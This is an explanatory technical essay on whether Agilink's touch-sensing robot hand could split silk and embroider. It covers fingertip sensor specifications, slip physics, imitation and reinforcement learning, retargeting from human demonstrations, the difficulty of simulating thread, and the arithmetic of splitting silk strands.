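*Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) presents the F-TAC Hand, which has 17 camera-based sensors covering 70 per cent of its surface at a resolution of 0.1 mm and keeps its full range of movement. Its designers saved space by making the sensor covers part of the hand's structure. In 600 real-world trials, the hand did significantly better at complex tasks than versions without touch. The trials are good evidence that dense touch sensing can improve a robot hand's performance, but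 they tested grasping, so they provide little evidence about handling thread.

The objection is also weaker for the Ultra-M, which needs only five cameras, one for each fingertip. Agilink uses simpler sensors for the palm, where fine detail matters less.

### When a thread starts to slip

Slip is the sliding of an object against the fingertip that holds it. A fingertip holds an object still as long as

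F(sideways) ≤ μ × F(pressing)

where μ is the coefficient of friction between the two surfaces. Suppose two fingertips pinch a silk thread, each pressing with 0.05 newtons, and μ is 0.4. Each can resist a sideways force of 0.02 newtons, so together they can withstand a pull of 0.04 newtons along the thread. A pull of 0.03 newtons puts 0.015 on each fingertip, and the grip holds with a quarter of its capacity to spare. If the pull rises to 0.05 newtons, the thread slides unless each finger presses with at least 0.0625 newtons.

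In principle, a controller could compare the two forces and squeeze harder when their ratio approaches μ. For a thread, this requires a very accurate sensor. If both readings in the example could be wrong by 0.005 newtons, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.18, which is safely below the limit, to 0.44, which is above it. The same error would not matter when holding a cup. The controller also does not know μ exactly, because friction changes with moisture, the finish on the silk and wear on the fingertip.

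A soft fingertip offers an earlier and more direct warning. It presses hardest in the middle of the contact patch and very lightly at the edge, so the edge loses its grip first. For a rounded, elastic fingertip on a flat surface, a textbook formula gives the radius of the part that still sticks:

c = a × (1 − F(sideways) / (μ × F(pressing)))^(1/3)

The radius of the whole patch is a. About 63 per cent of the patch's area still sticks at half the limit, 40 per cent at three quarters, as in the first case above, and 22 per cent at nine tenths. By then most of the patch is sliding, though the object as a whole has hardly moved.

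In the camera image, the dots near the centre move with the object while those near the edge lag behind. Software can look for this difference without knowing the friction coefficient. The controller can then tighten the grip or slow the arm to reduce the pull.

A thread is a more complicated case because it touches the pad along a narrow line. The pull on it is strongest where it leaves the fingertip, so sliding should begin at that end and spread along the line. The movements are also tiny. By the earlier estimate for a soft gel, 0.015 newtons shifts the dots by about 0.03 mm, and the difference between the sticking and sliding parts is even smaller. Early warning of a slip should therefore work better for a needle in a firm pinch than for a split strand under almost no tension.

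An embroiderer often wants the thread to slide, for example when she runs it between her fingers to smooth it. Antipov points out that to twist the fibres, the fingers must hold the thread while letting it turn freely. A controller that tightened the grip at every sign of movement would spoil both actions, so it has to distinguish intended sliding from unintended sliding.

UT Austin's *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip* reports on FORTE, a soft robotic hand with touch sensors that picks up potato chips and raspberries without crushing them. Thread is harder to hold by touch because it bends easily and covers little of a fingertip, while a potato chip keeps its shape until it breaks and is large enough to cover much of one. IEEE Spectrum states that the Ultra-M's sensors are designed to estimate slip but gives no figure for how often they detect it.

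### Agilink's figures for the sensors

IEEE Spectrum reports that, in Agilink's own tests, each fingertip sensor has a force resolution of about 0.005 newtons, a spatial resolution of about 0.04 mm and nearly 50,000 sensing points per square centimetre. The palm has more than 300 points that register force in three dimensions. Antipov cites Agilink's product page for a fingertip range of up to 30 newtons and a palm count of 300, and warns that these are the manufacturer's figures.

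The figures of 50,000 points per square centimetre and 0.04 mm spacing are both approximate, and they probably describe the same grid. A square grid of 50,000 points has about 224 along each 10 mm side, spaced about 0.045 mm apart. A spacing of exactly 0.04 mm would give 62,500 points.

Some descriptions of the hand give 0.08 mm instead. Most likely, 0.04 mm is the distance between neighbouring points and 0.08 mm is the finest detail the sensor can separate. To tell two thin ridges apart, the sensor needs a point on each ridge and another in the gap between them, so the ridges must be at least two spacings apart, or 0.08 to 0.09 mm. The arithmetic fits well, but this is a guess, and the 0.08 mm figure might instead come from a different version of the sensor.

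The "sensing points" are almost certainly camera pixels. At 50,000 per square centimetre, a pad of two square centimetres would have 100,000, and even an old 640 by 480 webcam has about three times as many. Huxiu warns against treating pixels as separate force gauges, because the gel spreads each touch and neighbouring pixels largely record the same dent. Agilink's figures support this. If each point needed 0.005 newtons to register a touch, an even touch over one square centimetre would take 250 newtons, more than eight times the sensor's range. The 0.005-newton force resolution must therefore apply to the fingertip as a whole.

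The sensor's stated resolution of 0.005 newtons is about the weight of a piece of office paper not much bigger than a playing card. IEEE Spectrum compares it to the weight of a sheet of paper, but an A4 sheet weighs 5 grams, or about 0.05 newtons, which is ten times as much. A 30 cm length of silk thread might weigh only a hundredth of a gram, or 0.0001 newtons, so the fingertip can register the thread only through the pinch and the pull on it.

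The most surprising part of the specification is the combination of fine resolution and wide range, with a range 6,000 times the resolution. *Giving Robots a Gentle Touch* (gHale, 2026) describes how hard it is to have both. Pressure sensors that register a faint pulse usually reach their maximum under moderate contact, while those for heavy loads miss a gentle touch. One remedy is to cover a rubbery surface with microscopic pyramids, whose sharp tips give way easily and whose broad bases resist stronger pressure.

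A camera-based pad has a similar advantage if its surface is curved, because a light touch dents only a small area and a heavy touch flattens a much larger one. But the image probably changes less and less as the gel flattens, so the resolution is likely 0.005 newtons for light touches and much coarser near 30 newtons. This would be a sensible compromise, because embroidery mostly needs sensitivity to light touches.

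Both of Agilink's figures seem achievable, since the best research fingertips can resolve forces of about 0.001 newtons and surface features of 0.007 mm. But resolution is only the smallest change a sensor can register, and a sensor with fine resolution can still give readings that are consistently too high or too low. In the Spectrum article, Agilink gives the resolution but not the accuracy.

The table compares the figures with those for two other devices. *OmniHand O12* is AgiBot's product page for the older OmniHand Pro 2025. The Uhand, made in Suzhou by Changingtek Robotics (2026), is a portable device for recording touch and movement.

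| Device | Sensing points | Force resolution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, fingertip | about 50,000 per cm² | 0.005 N | up to 30 N |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, palm | about 300 in total | – | – |
| OmniHand Pro 2025 | over 150 in total | 0.01 N | 0–50 N |
| Changingtek Uhand | 2.34 per cm² | 0.1 N | 0–160 N |

According to its specifications, the Ultra-M is only twice as sensitive to force as its predecessor and has a smaller range, but it senses much finer detail. The Uhand's sensing points are about 6.5 mm apart, so a thread could lie between two rows of them. If the Ultra-M's palm sensors cover 80 square centimetres, they are about 5 mm apart, which is close enough to sense a frame or a stretched cloth but too far apart to find a strand of silk. Only the fingertips can do that. As an example of what they can sense, Agilink says the hand can recognise the texture of a feather.

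### Why thin things are hard to feel

*ARISTO Hand Gives Robots a Human Touch*, an article about a tendon-driven research hand, explains that robots struggle to peel tape or pull a memory card from its slot because they cannot line up their fingertips properly, detect tiny contact forces, or keep stable contact with a small edge. All three problems apply to silk, and split silk adds another because it is so thin.

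When an embroiderer divides a thread into 16 equal strands, each strand has a sixteenth of the thread's cross-sectional area and a quarter of its diameter. If the thread were 0.2 mm thick, each strand would be about 0.05 mm thick, roughly the width of one sensing point. A strand pinched evenly between two pads would dent each pad by no more than 0.025 mm.

The strand's length makes it easier to detect. A strand that crosses 10 mm of the pad passes over more than 200 points in a row, and software can find a faint line that long even if no single point gives a clear signal. Detecting a strand and its direction should be easier than measuring its thickness. Telling whether the fingers hold one strand or two side by side would be harder still.

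Force is a bigger problem because two soft pads closing on a very thin strand bulge around it and touch each other on both sides, so much of the pinch passes directly from one pad to the other. In the friction example, each fingertip pressed with 0.05 newtons and could resist a sideways force of 0.02 newtons. If only a fifth of the pressing force reached the strand, that limit would fall to 0.004 newtons, below the sensor's stated resolution. The strand could then slip out while the total force on the pad still looked safe. A controller would do better to follow the groove in the image than to rely on the total force.

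*LightTact*, by Lin, Huo and colleagues, points out that most touch sensors need a surface to deform before they can detect contact, so they respond poorly to liquids and very soft materials. The fingertip it describes detects contact without deforming. It blocks outside light and suppresses its own internal lighting so that the contact itself is visible to the camera. This could in principle reveal a strand resting on the fingertip before it presses hard enough to leave a groove, but the camera can't estimate the force of a touch that causes no deformation.

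Dong, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a sensor without the usual fixed opaque layer. Its camera can detect objects at a distance as well as sense fine texture on contact. In needlework, this could let a fingertip line up with a strand before touching it and risking pushing it aside.

A needle is easier to feel than a strand because steel is stiff and leaves a clear groove. However, Liu notes that the finger pads deform under contact, which shifts the needle. The sensor relies on this softness, but it makes the needle harder to aim. If the gel compresses 0.1 mm more at one end of a 5 mm grip than at the other, the needle tilts by just over one degree, and a point 25 mm beyond the fingers moves by 0.5 mm. The relief map should help, because a tilted needle leaves a groove that is deeper at one end, and the controller can correct for the tilt.

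### Wear, delay and drift

The gel is the part most likely to wear out. According to Huxiu, a soft gel deforms more and produces a clearer image but ages faster, while a hard gel or a thicker reflective skin lasts longer but hides fine texture. The article bases this on how the sensors work, not on endurance tests, so it gives no useful lifespan for a particular pad. Silk should cause little wear, but one careless movement of the needle could cut the skin and let light in. The standard remedy is a replaceable pad, though a new one may not deform or reflect light exactly as the old one did.

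Delay matters most when a thread is moving. According to Huxiu, these sensors typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second, and turning a picture into a force reading takes tens of milliseconds in all, while smooth control of contact needs a response within 1 to 4 milliseconds. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, a thread moving at 100 mm a second would slide 4 mm before the controller could react, while one moving at 10 mm a second would slide only 0.4 mm. A robot can therefore compensate for slow sensors by working slowly, which is acceptable in a demonstration but would be costly in a workshop.

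IEEE Spectrum gives no frame rate for the Ultra-M. Designers can add a second, faster sensor to the fingertip to detect slipping earlier than a camera can, and one research fingertip registers vibrations of up to 10,000 cycles a second. Sliding often causes a faint vibration, so such a sensor could signal a slip while the camera's images are still being processed to locate the thread. It is doubtful that a split strand vibrates strongly enough for the sensor to detect.

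Drift is slower and easier to overlook. The gel creeps under pressure, the lamps fade, and oil or humidity changes the surface, so the same touch gradually produces a different picture. Huxiu notes that the camera keeps producing images, so the readings can be wrong without any obvious sign of a fault. Photographing the untouched pad before each task and subtracting that picture from later ones corrects for fading lamps or a permanent mark, but not for a gel that has become stiffer.

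*MagicGripper* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor with several layers of grid inside a 3D-printed gel. In the paper's tests, the sensor estimated force reliably despite mechanical and manufacturing variation. That is encouraging for anyone who has to replace pads or make five fingertips that give the same readings.

Much of the remaining work is joining the sensor to the hand. In July, the British research agency ARIA (2026) published an interview about how the sensor company Touchlab and the hand maker Shadow combined their products. They had to work on mechanical design, electronics, communication, calibration, software and testing. Agilink makes the whole hand, which should simplify some of this, but it still has to calibrate five soft fingertips that will age at different rates. The thumb and index finger will probably wear out first.

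## How an embroiderer's skill can be taught to a robot hand

A program called a policy turns the readings from the hand's calibrated fingertips into movements. It is usually a trained neural network that uses camera images, touch readings and joint angles to choose the next small movement for each motor, many times a second. Engineers can also script the movements themselves or have a person control the hand.

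### What is known about Fu's part

Agilink's "taught" and Kardoudi's "train" could each cover anything from an afternoon of demonstrations to months of recording sessions.

According to Liu, the embroidery teacher demonstrated the later splits of the silk and worked through them with the robot. Liu takes this to mean that the robot was learning from real work and not just watching. A neural network does not normally improve during such a session; engineers record it, add it to the training data and retrain the network later. Liu does not say whether Agilink did this, so it is unclear how the robot learned from the work.

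Liu names a training method for picking up the thread, but not for threading the needle, stretching the fabric or stitching. To pick up the thread, the hand moves some fingers while keeping the others still. Agilink trained this skill by combining earlier recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time, with reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error. This implies that Agilink used a trained policy for the skill, at least during development.

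Fu demonstrated and worked alongside the hand, but Liu does not report whether she also wore a capture device, controlled the hand herself or advised the engineers. Liu also does not identify the person who teleoperated it.

### Fixed movements and remote control

The oldest way to program a robot is to store a list of positions and play them back. An engineer moves the hand to each position, saves the joint angles, and sets the speed of movement between positions. This method works well for computer-controlled embroidery machines because the frame holds the cloth and the machine holds the needle in the exact positions the program was written for.

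Fixed movements work less well with loose thread. If a strand lies 1 mm to the left of where it lay last time, the fingers may close on nothing. Engineers can make the program more tolerant of such shifts by adding conditions such as "close until the fingertip registers 0.05 newtons", but they have to foresee every situation that needs one. A robot might still sensibly use fixed movements between the difficult parts, such as when bringing an open hand to the frame.

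Teleoperation avoids the need to foresee everything, because an operator watches what the robot hand does and corrects it. The operator typically wears a glove that measures finger positions, and a computer converts each reading into joint angles for the robot. The software can also scale movements down, as surgical robots routinely do, so that 10 mm of the operator's movement becomes 2 mm of the robot's and any tremor shrinks in proportion.

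The main weakness of teleoperation is that the operator can see the thread but usually can't feel it. Vibration in the glove is a poor substitute for feeling that a strand is about to snap. This is a particular problem for a craft expert like Fu, because much of her skill depends on what her fingers feel. At the controls she would be partly a beginner again, and a practised operator who had never embroidered might do better. Jiang describes teleoperation data as high in quality but expensive and dependent on specialist operators.

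The data's quality comes from recording the robot itself. Each session captures the robot's joint angles, camera images and touch readings, matched to the movements its motors made. A policy can learn from this data with little conversion.

### Learning from recordings

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy on recordings of a task being done. They first collect demonstrations, often dozens or hundreds for one skill, with the objects in slightly different places each time. They then cut each recording into moments and pair what the sensors registered, o(t), with the movement that followed, a(t). Training adjusts the network π to make its errors as small as possible:

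L = Σ ‖π(o(t)) − a(t)‖²

The formula adds up the squared differences between the network's movements and the teacher's. Finally, the engineers run the policy on the robot without the teacher.

A policy trained in this simple way can fail even when every demonstration was good. Suppose the teacher passes to the left of a needle in half the recordings and to the right in the other half. The movement with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which goes straight into the needle. Newer policies avoid this by learning the range of possible movements and choosing one.

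Small errors that build up over time are harder to deal with. Suppose a policy makes 30 decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A 20-second movement involves 600 decisions, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent. A skilled teacher rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. After a mistake, the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

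If the policy recovered from each mistake at once, it would make less than one bad decision on average in a 20-second movement. If it never recovered, every decision after the first mistake would be wrong, or about 150 of the 600 on average. In a 40-second movement, that would rise to about 500 of 1,200, more than three times as many. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of a task's length.

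Zhao, Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), when they trained a robot with two arms and simple grippers to pass the end of a Velcro cable tie through its own small loop. After 100 demonstrations, the robot lifted the tie in 92 per cent of attempts, grasped it with the second arm in 40 per cent, and completed the task in 20 per cent. The same method did much better on most of their other tasks. Silk is less stiff than a cable tie, so it would probably be harder to thread.

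Their policy planned a batch of movements at a time, which leaves fewer points where errors can enter. Another remedy is to let the policy run until it goes wrong, then have the teacher show what to do from there. If Agilink kept recordings of Fu helping the hand with half-split silk, they would be valuable for this kind of training.

Embroidery is especially prone to this kind of error because each action changes the conditions for the next. Liu notes that the state of the strands after one split determines how to make the next split, and that the robot has to leave enough room after each stitch for another. A policy can therefore complete a stitch in a way that makes the next one impossible.

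In a trial at a factory in Shaoxing, one of Agilink's hands helped to assemble and test other hands in a sequence of 72 steps. Jiang reports a success rate of 98 per cent. To reach that rate if every step had to work first time and failures were independent, each step would need to succeed 99.97 per cent of the time. With one retry allowed per step, each attempt would need to succeed 98.3 per cent of the time.

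The factory system relies on retries. Its software, Omni-Maestro, has one module that checks whether a step has worked, another that chooses what to do next, and a third that tracks the state of the workstation. When a screw failed to go in, the robot went back, realigned it and tried again. It also kept working when testers pushed its arm, moved the base that held the parts, and changed the lighting.

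The trial is good evidence that Agilink can organise a long task, but mistakes are harder to correct when working with silk. A robot can take out a crooked screw, but if it snaps a strand, it has to start again with a new piece of thread.

### From a human hand to a robot hand

Recording a person's own hands is cheaper than teleoperation and lets an expert work almost normally. But the recordings show how human fingers move, and these differ from the robot's in length, thickness and range of movement. The recorded movements therefore have to be converted into ones the robot can make, which is called retargeting.

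Copying the angle of each joint is the obvious method, but it works badly for a pinch. If a person's finger is 75 mm long and the robot's is 80 mm, the same angles can leave the robot's fingertip 5 mm from where the person's was. The thumb has its own error, so the two tips may collide or fail to meet. Most retargeting software therefore tries to match the positions of the fingertips, for example by choosing the joint angles q that minimise

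E(q) = Σ w(i) ‖s × h(i) − r(i, q)‖²

Here h(i) is the line from one human fingertip to another, and r(i, q) is the corresponding line on the robot. The factor s adjusts for the difference in hand size, and w(i) sets how much each pair of fingertips matters. The software solves this for every frame of the recording.

A 60 mm gap between a person's thumb and forefinger can reasonably become 64 mm on a robot hand about 7 per cent larger. But a small object such as a needle has the same thickness in either hand, so the scale factor s has to approach 1 as the fingertips close. The thumb and forefinger must also be weighted far more heavily than the idle fingers.

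Even if the robot matches the person's finger positions perfectly, it does not reproduce the force. Suppose a soft robot fingertip compresses by 0.1 mm under a pinch of 0.05 newtons. If the finger stops 0.1 mm too early, the force drops to zero, and if it goes 0.1 mm too far, the force roughly doubles. For a thread, the recording should therefore include how hard the person pressed, and the robot should adjust its fingers to match that force.

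Agilink's OmniGlove Pro records movement and touch. According to Jiang, each fingertip has a magnetic position sensor and an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration, and the glove locates each fingertip to within 0.1 mm. Magnetic tracking is useful for needlework because it still works when the fingers hide each other from a camera, but nearby metal can disturb it. Jiang says combining the two sensors is meant to resist interference.

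The glove has 746 touch points with a resolution of 3 mm, about 75 times coarser than the 0.04 mm Agilink states for the embroidering hand's fingertips. It can record that the wearer pinched something and roughly how hard, but not the narrow groove a strand makes in the skin. It also puts material between the wearer and the silk, so an embroiderer might not work quite as she usually does. Agilink presented the glove at an event in October, a month after the embroidery video, and Jiang does not connect it with Fu.

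Agilink has also claimed that a capture device with the same joint layout as the robot hand removes the need for retargeting. Such a device is a light exoskeleton with one hinge for each robot joint. The wearer's fingers move the hinges, a sensor reads each angle, and the robot copies the angles directly. The idea is geometrically sound, but the fingertips end up in the same places only if the distances between the hinges match the robot's, as well as their number and arrangement.

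Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach in *DexUMI* (2025). They designed an exoskeleton for each of two robot hands, so that a wearer could make only movements the robot could repeat. The camera still recorded a human hand, which would not be in view when the robot used the policy, so they edited the videos to show the robot's hand instead. Their policies succeeded in 86 per cent of trials on average. The study supports Agilink's claim about movement, but also shows that matching joints does not remove every difference between the person and the robot.

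Some differences would remain for silk in particular, because a robot's gel pads grip thread differently from skin and its motors do not follow commands perfectly. An exoskeleton also restricts the wearer, so someone who normally rolls a strand with a slight twist of the fingertip may have to find another way if the robot has no joint for that twist.

Data from the OmniGlove Pro goes through retargeting. Huang Bidan, Agilink's chief scientist for embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body), said at the October event that a recording is "robot-ready" only if a real robot can replay it after processing and get the same result as the person. Huang gave the example of moving coffee from one place to another, with the objects starting in their original positions. This is a sensible minimum standard, since a recording that fails on replay is probably poor training data. But it doesn't test whether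 the policy can cope when the coffee is somewhere else. The test is also harder to apply to thread, because nobody can put a loose strand back exactly as it was.

### Practice, and why thread is hard to simulate

Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstration for every situation. The robot tries a movement, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. For splitting silk, the score might rise when two strands separate and fall when one breaks. Designers have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because if it rewarded only separation, the robot could score well by tearing the thread in half.

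The first attempts are little better than random, so researchers often run them in a simulation, where nothing breaks and thousands of virtual hands can practise at once. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a requested position, using about 100 years of simulated practice run in about 50 hours. The researchers randomly varied the simulation's friction, weights and other properties so that the real hand would be like one more variation. On the real hand, the policy managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with zero when trained without the random variation.

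A rigid block is fairly easy to simulate because six numbers describe its position and orientation. A thread is harder because it can bend anywhere. To show how a strand 0.05 mm thick wraps around a fingertip, a simulator might need to divide it into pieces no longer than it is thick. A 30 cm strand would then have at least 6,000 pieces, any of which could touch any other.

Silk's stiffness along its length makes matters worse. The speed of a tug along a thread is

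v = √(E / ρ)

where E is the stiffness of the material and ρ its density. With typical values for silk of around 10 gigapascals and 1,300 kg per cubic metre, the tug travels at nearly 2.8 km a second. A simple simulator has to take time steps shorter than the tug needs to cross one piece. Even with fairly coarse pieces of 1 mm, that means some 2.8 million steps for each simulated second. Better methods can take much longer steps, but they tend to damp out small, quick movements, such as a strand springing loose.

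How easily split silk bends is uncertain for a different reason. Embroidery silk is a bundle of fine filaments. If they slide freely past each other, the stiffness depends only on their number, so one strand of a thread split into 16 bends 16 times more easily than the whole thread. If they were locked together like a solid rod, the stiffness would depend on the fourth power of the diameter, and the same strand, a quarter as thick as the thread, would bend 256 times more easily. Real silk presumably falls somewhere in between, depending on twist, moisture and how strongly the filaments cling together. OpenAI's method of varying properties at random would mean training for that whole range, and a policy that copes with all of it may have to be slow and cautious.

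The simulation would also have to predict what the touch sensors register, including how the gel closes around a strand and how that appears in the internal camera's image. If any of these parts were wrong, the policy could learn a movement that works only in the simulation.

Practising on the real robot avoids the problem but takes time. If each attempt took two minutes, including laying out new silk, 1,000 attempts would take over 33 hours. Starting with teleoperation data, as Agilink did for picking up thread, can save time because a policy that already copies a person fairly well wastes fewer attempts. Practice can then improve the policy. Liu does not specify whether the practice took place in a simulation or on the real hand. Jiang reports that in the factory trial, Agilink used reinforcement learning on the real robot to refine individual steps.

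### What touch data adds to training

Several recent studies have tested whether policies for multi-fingered hands benefit from touch. In *KineDex* (2025), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had a person guide the robot's fingers by hand, so the robot's sensors recorded each demonstration and the movements didn't need retargeting. They trained policies on camera images and touch readings, and had the robot control its grip force as well as its finger positions. The policies succeeded in 74.4 per cent of trials across a set of tasks that included squeezing toothpaste onto a brush. The paper reports this as a 57.7 per cent improvement over a version without force control. That comparison is stronger evidence for controlling force than for touch readings alone.

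In the same study, hand-over-hand guidance produced data more than twice as fast as teleoperation. Nearly every guided recording was successful, compared with fewer than half of the teleoperated ones. Guiding a robot's fingers around a split strand would be awkward, though, because the teacher's hand would need to fit into the same small space.

In *OSMO* (2025), Yin, Qi and colleagues come closer to learning from an expert's own hands. They built a glove with 12 touch sensors that measure pressing and sideways force, and both the person and the robot wore the same kind of glove. They trained the policy entirely on human demonstrations. In a wiping task that required steady pressure, the policy with touch succeeded in 72 per cent of trials and did better than vision-only versions, mainly because it avoided contact failures. This is direct evidence that touch recorded on a human hand can help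 a robot, but wiping requires much more force than holding silk, and the result comes from a single task.

In *ViTacFormer*, Heng, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to predict what its touch sensors would register next. They report success rates about 50 per cent higher than those of earlier systems, and an 11-stage task that the robot performed by itself for two and a half minutes. Prediction should be useful for handling thread, because a policy that expects the tension to rise can slow the hand before the thread tightens.

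A project from September 2026 applies prediction on a larger scale. The company Xspark AI and four universities built DexTouch-WM, according to Zhidongxi's article *懂接触、会预判，视触世界模型来了* (2026) ("A visuotactile world model that understands contact and can anticipate"). DexTouch-WM is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if a robot makes a given series of movements. It predicts both the video and the pressure across two hands. The article explains that two movements can look almost the same on camera while the pressure differs or the object slips, especially when the palm hides the object.

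The researchers kept 5 hours of robot data fixed and added 10, 50 or 100 hours of recordings from people doing 50 everyday two-handed tasks. The people wore gloves with the same layout of touch sensors as the robot's hands. With 100 hours added, a standard measure of picture quality rose from 23.5 to 27.1 decibels, which means the average squared error in the pictures more than halved. The error in predicted geometry fell from 0.128 to 0.100.

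The model's best score for predicting contact was 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of real contacts that the model predicts with the share of its predicted contacts that are real. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about three in ten real contacts, and about three in ten of its predicted contacts would be false. This is useful progress, but a robot would need much better predictions to plan a pinch on a single strand.

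These results measure prediction rather than success at a task, and they compare larger and smaller amounts of human data, so they don't show whether touch helps. They still matter for silk because thread is difficult to simulate, and a good world model could replace some of that simulation by learning how thread behaves from recordings, without anyone having to write down the physics. It would need many recordings of people handling thread, and practised embroiderers would be a good source.

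### Agilink's data and its "Contact Intelligence" models

At the October event, Huang compared today's large AI models to a brain in a vat that has seen endless pictures and videos but never touched anything. According to Jiang, this is why such models fail so often at delicate work that depends on force and touch. The argument describes the data fairly, since internet video contains no pressure readings, but Agilink also has a commercial interest in making it because the company sells robot hands and touch-sensing gloves.

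Gasgoo does not explain how Agilink's planned "Contact Intelligence" models work, though the name suggests training on touch as well as vision. Liu mentions neither these models nor DUET, an architecture Agilink has also named, when describing the training, so there is no good reason to credit either with the stitching.

Experts told Ziniu News that teleoperation gives good training data but costs too much, while video from a body-worn camera is plentiful but does not record touch. Gloves fall between the two, and Agilink's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, favours them because people can record while going about their normal day. An embroiderer could in principle record many hours of work this way, if she could still feel her thread through the gloves.

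Agilink also hopes for what Gasgoo calls a "data flywheel". As Ziniu News describes it, every hand sold becomes another source of data, more data improves the algorithms, and better algorithms let the hands do more kinds of work. This could be an advantage for a company with thousands of hands in use, but it depends on customers agreeing to share their recordings. Many of Agilink's hands also have fewer joints than the one that embroidered, so their data would need retargeting too, and recordings of a simple hand picking up boxes would be of little use for learning to handle silk.

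Other researchers could check some of this if they had the data. Gasgoo's undated funding report says that Agilink would spend part of the money on open-source datasets, and the company promised one for late 2026. Ziniu News's report on the October event describes the glove and the replay of its recordings on a robot, but does not mention a published dataset. The promised dataset will help explain the embroidery only if it includes recordings of thread.

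## Splitting the silk and threading the needle

Before stitching, an embroiderer has to split the silk to the right thickness and thread the needle. Both tasks are hard for a robot hand because a split strand is narrower than the hand's positioning error and bends under forces too small for its fingertips to detect.

### How an embroiderer splits silk

To split embroidery silk, which has little or no twist, the embroiderer separates its fibres into bundles along the whole length of the thread, ideally without breaking any. *Embroidery Techniques from Around the World*, by the Embroiderers' Guild of America (EGA), lists the usual Suzhou fractions as halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and adds that some embroiderers go finer. Pu Fengjuan's 60 filaments are an example.

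In *Awl with Flat Silk & Questions Answered*, Mary Corbet, who runs an embroidery website, describes how her fellow embroiderer Anne Gomes separates strands of Japanese flat silk by hand. Gomes hitches the silk round an awl that stands in a hole in her embroidery frame. With her palms up, she passes the silk quickly from one hand to the other, working down its length towards herself. She lifts it lightly and lets it drop, never gripping it, and the strands separate. Suzhou embroiderers' methods differ in detail (Pu divides the thread with the tip of a needle), but a fixed far end and a light touch help either way.

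Rough fingertips and the edges of nails catch flat silk, so Corbet scrubs her hands with olive oil and sugar for a couple of days before she works with it. One of her readers wears fingertips cut from medical gloves. A robot's rubbery finger pads should resemble those glove tips more than a rough thumb, although a seam at the edge of a pad could snag a fibre as a nail does.

A twisted thread needs an extra step. With 100 turns per metre, a 30 cm length has 30 turns in it. If the embroiderer simply pulls the two halves apart from one end, the turns bunch up ahead of the split until the thread locks. She has to let the thread spin as she goes, or roll the twist out first. When two flat pads roll a thread of width d by sliding a distance s past each other, the thread makes

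turns = s / (2πd)

A 5 mm slide turns a thread 0.15 mm wide about five times, so a hand would need about six slides to remove the 30 turns.

This explains why the fingers have different roles in reports on the robot. Antipov writes that one finger has to separate the wanted strand while the others hold the thread taut, and Medvedev describes the same division of labour. A two-pronged gripper could hold the thread but would have no finger free to split it. The number of independent fingers therefore matters more for splitting silk than for holding a needle.

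### How far the robot got by itself

By Liu's account, the robot did only the first two or three splitting operations alone, so the finest strand it made by itself was a quarter or, at best, an eighth of the thread. Three operations would have produced an eighth if the robot kept halving one strand, but only quarters if it split every strand at each stage. An embroiderer who needs a single sixteenth can get it in four splits by repeatedly halving one strand and putting the other half aside. Turning the whole thread into 16 strands takes 15 splits (1 + 2 + 4 + 8).

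Splitting a thread into sixteen strands is therefore ordinary in the craft, and if the robot got that far at all, it had a person's help. The later splits are also harder. Liu explains that as the strands get finer, the tension and position of each affect the others.

Any unevenness also builds up from one split to the next. If every split divides the fibres 55 to 45 instead of evenly, then after four splits the thickest strand has 9.2 per cent of the original thread (0.55⁴) and the thinnest has 4.1 per cent (0.45⁴), when each should have 6.25 per cent. The thickest strand is more than twice as heavy as the thinnest, and the difference could be visible in a smooth area of satin-like stitches.

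### How thin the strands are

Cross-sectional area grows with the square of the diameter, so when a thread of diameter d splits into n equal parts, each strand has a diameter of

d / √n

The width of the thread itself is less certain. The earlier example used 0.2 mm, which gives strands of 0.05 mm. The thread may be slightly narrower, because Liu puts the needle's eye at no more than 0.15 mm, and a much wider thread would be hard to pass through whole. The limit isn't strict, because the eyes of embroidery needles are usually long slots and loose silk can flatten to fit one.

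Assuming each of Pu's 60 filaments was at least one whole silk fibre, her thread must have been at least about 0.12 mm wide. A single fibre is typically about 0.012 mm across once its natural gum is removed, and 60 of them would make a thread of that width if they filled perhaps 60 per cent of the space, with air between them. Agilink may have used a different kind of thread, but the two estimates are close enough to make 0.15 mm a reasonable working figure.

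The table uses that width, the same fibre size and packing, and a typical strength for silk of 500 newtons per square millimetre.

| Parts | Width of each strand | Fibres in each strand | Force to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 mm | about 94 | 5.3 N |
| 2 | 0.11 mm | about 47 | 2.7 N |
| 4 | 0.075 mm | about 23 | 1.3 N |
| 8 | 0.053 mm | about 12 | 0.7 N |
| 16 | 0.038 mm | about 6 | 0.3 N |

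EGA compares Suzhou silk to human hair. Hair is mostly between 0.05 and 0.1 mm thick, which matches the quarter and eighth strands. In the last split, the embroiderer divides about a dozen fibres into two groups of six, and one stray fibre makes the groups seven and five.

Agilink gives the hand's repeatability as ±0.2 mm, which is more than five times the width of a sixteenth strand. A finger sent back to the stored position of a gap between two bundles of fibres could therefore land on the wrong side of the strand. The hand has to find the strand first and then move relative to it. Small relative movements can be more precise than ±0.2 mm because part of the error is the same before and after the movement, so it cancels out.

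### How much pull a strand can take

A one-sixteenth strand breaks at about 0.3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 34 g object. This is 60 or 70 times the smallest force the fingertips can detect, so in principle the hand can sense the pull well before the strand breaks.

Friction also gives the strand some protection. In the earlier example of a pinch, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingertips could resist a pull of 0.8 times the force each one applied. To hold a strand firmly enough to snap it, each fingertip would have to press on the silk itself with about 0.4 newtons. In a lighter pinch, the strand slides out before it breaks, which is annoying but better than a broken strand.

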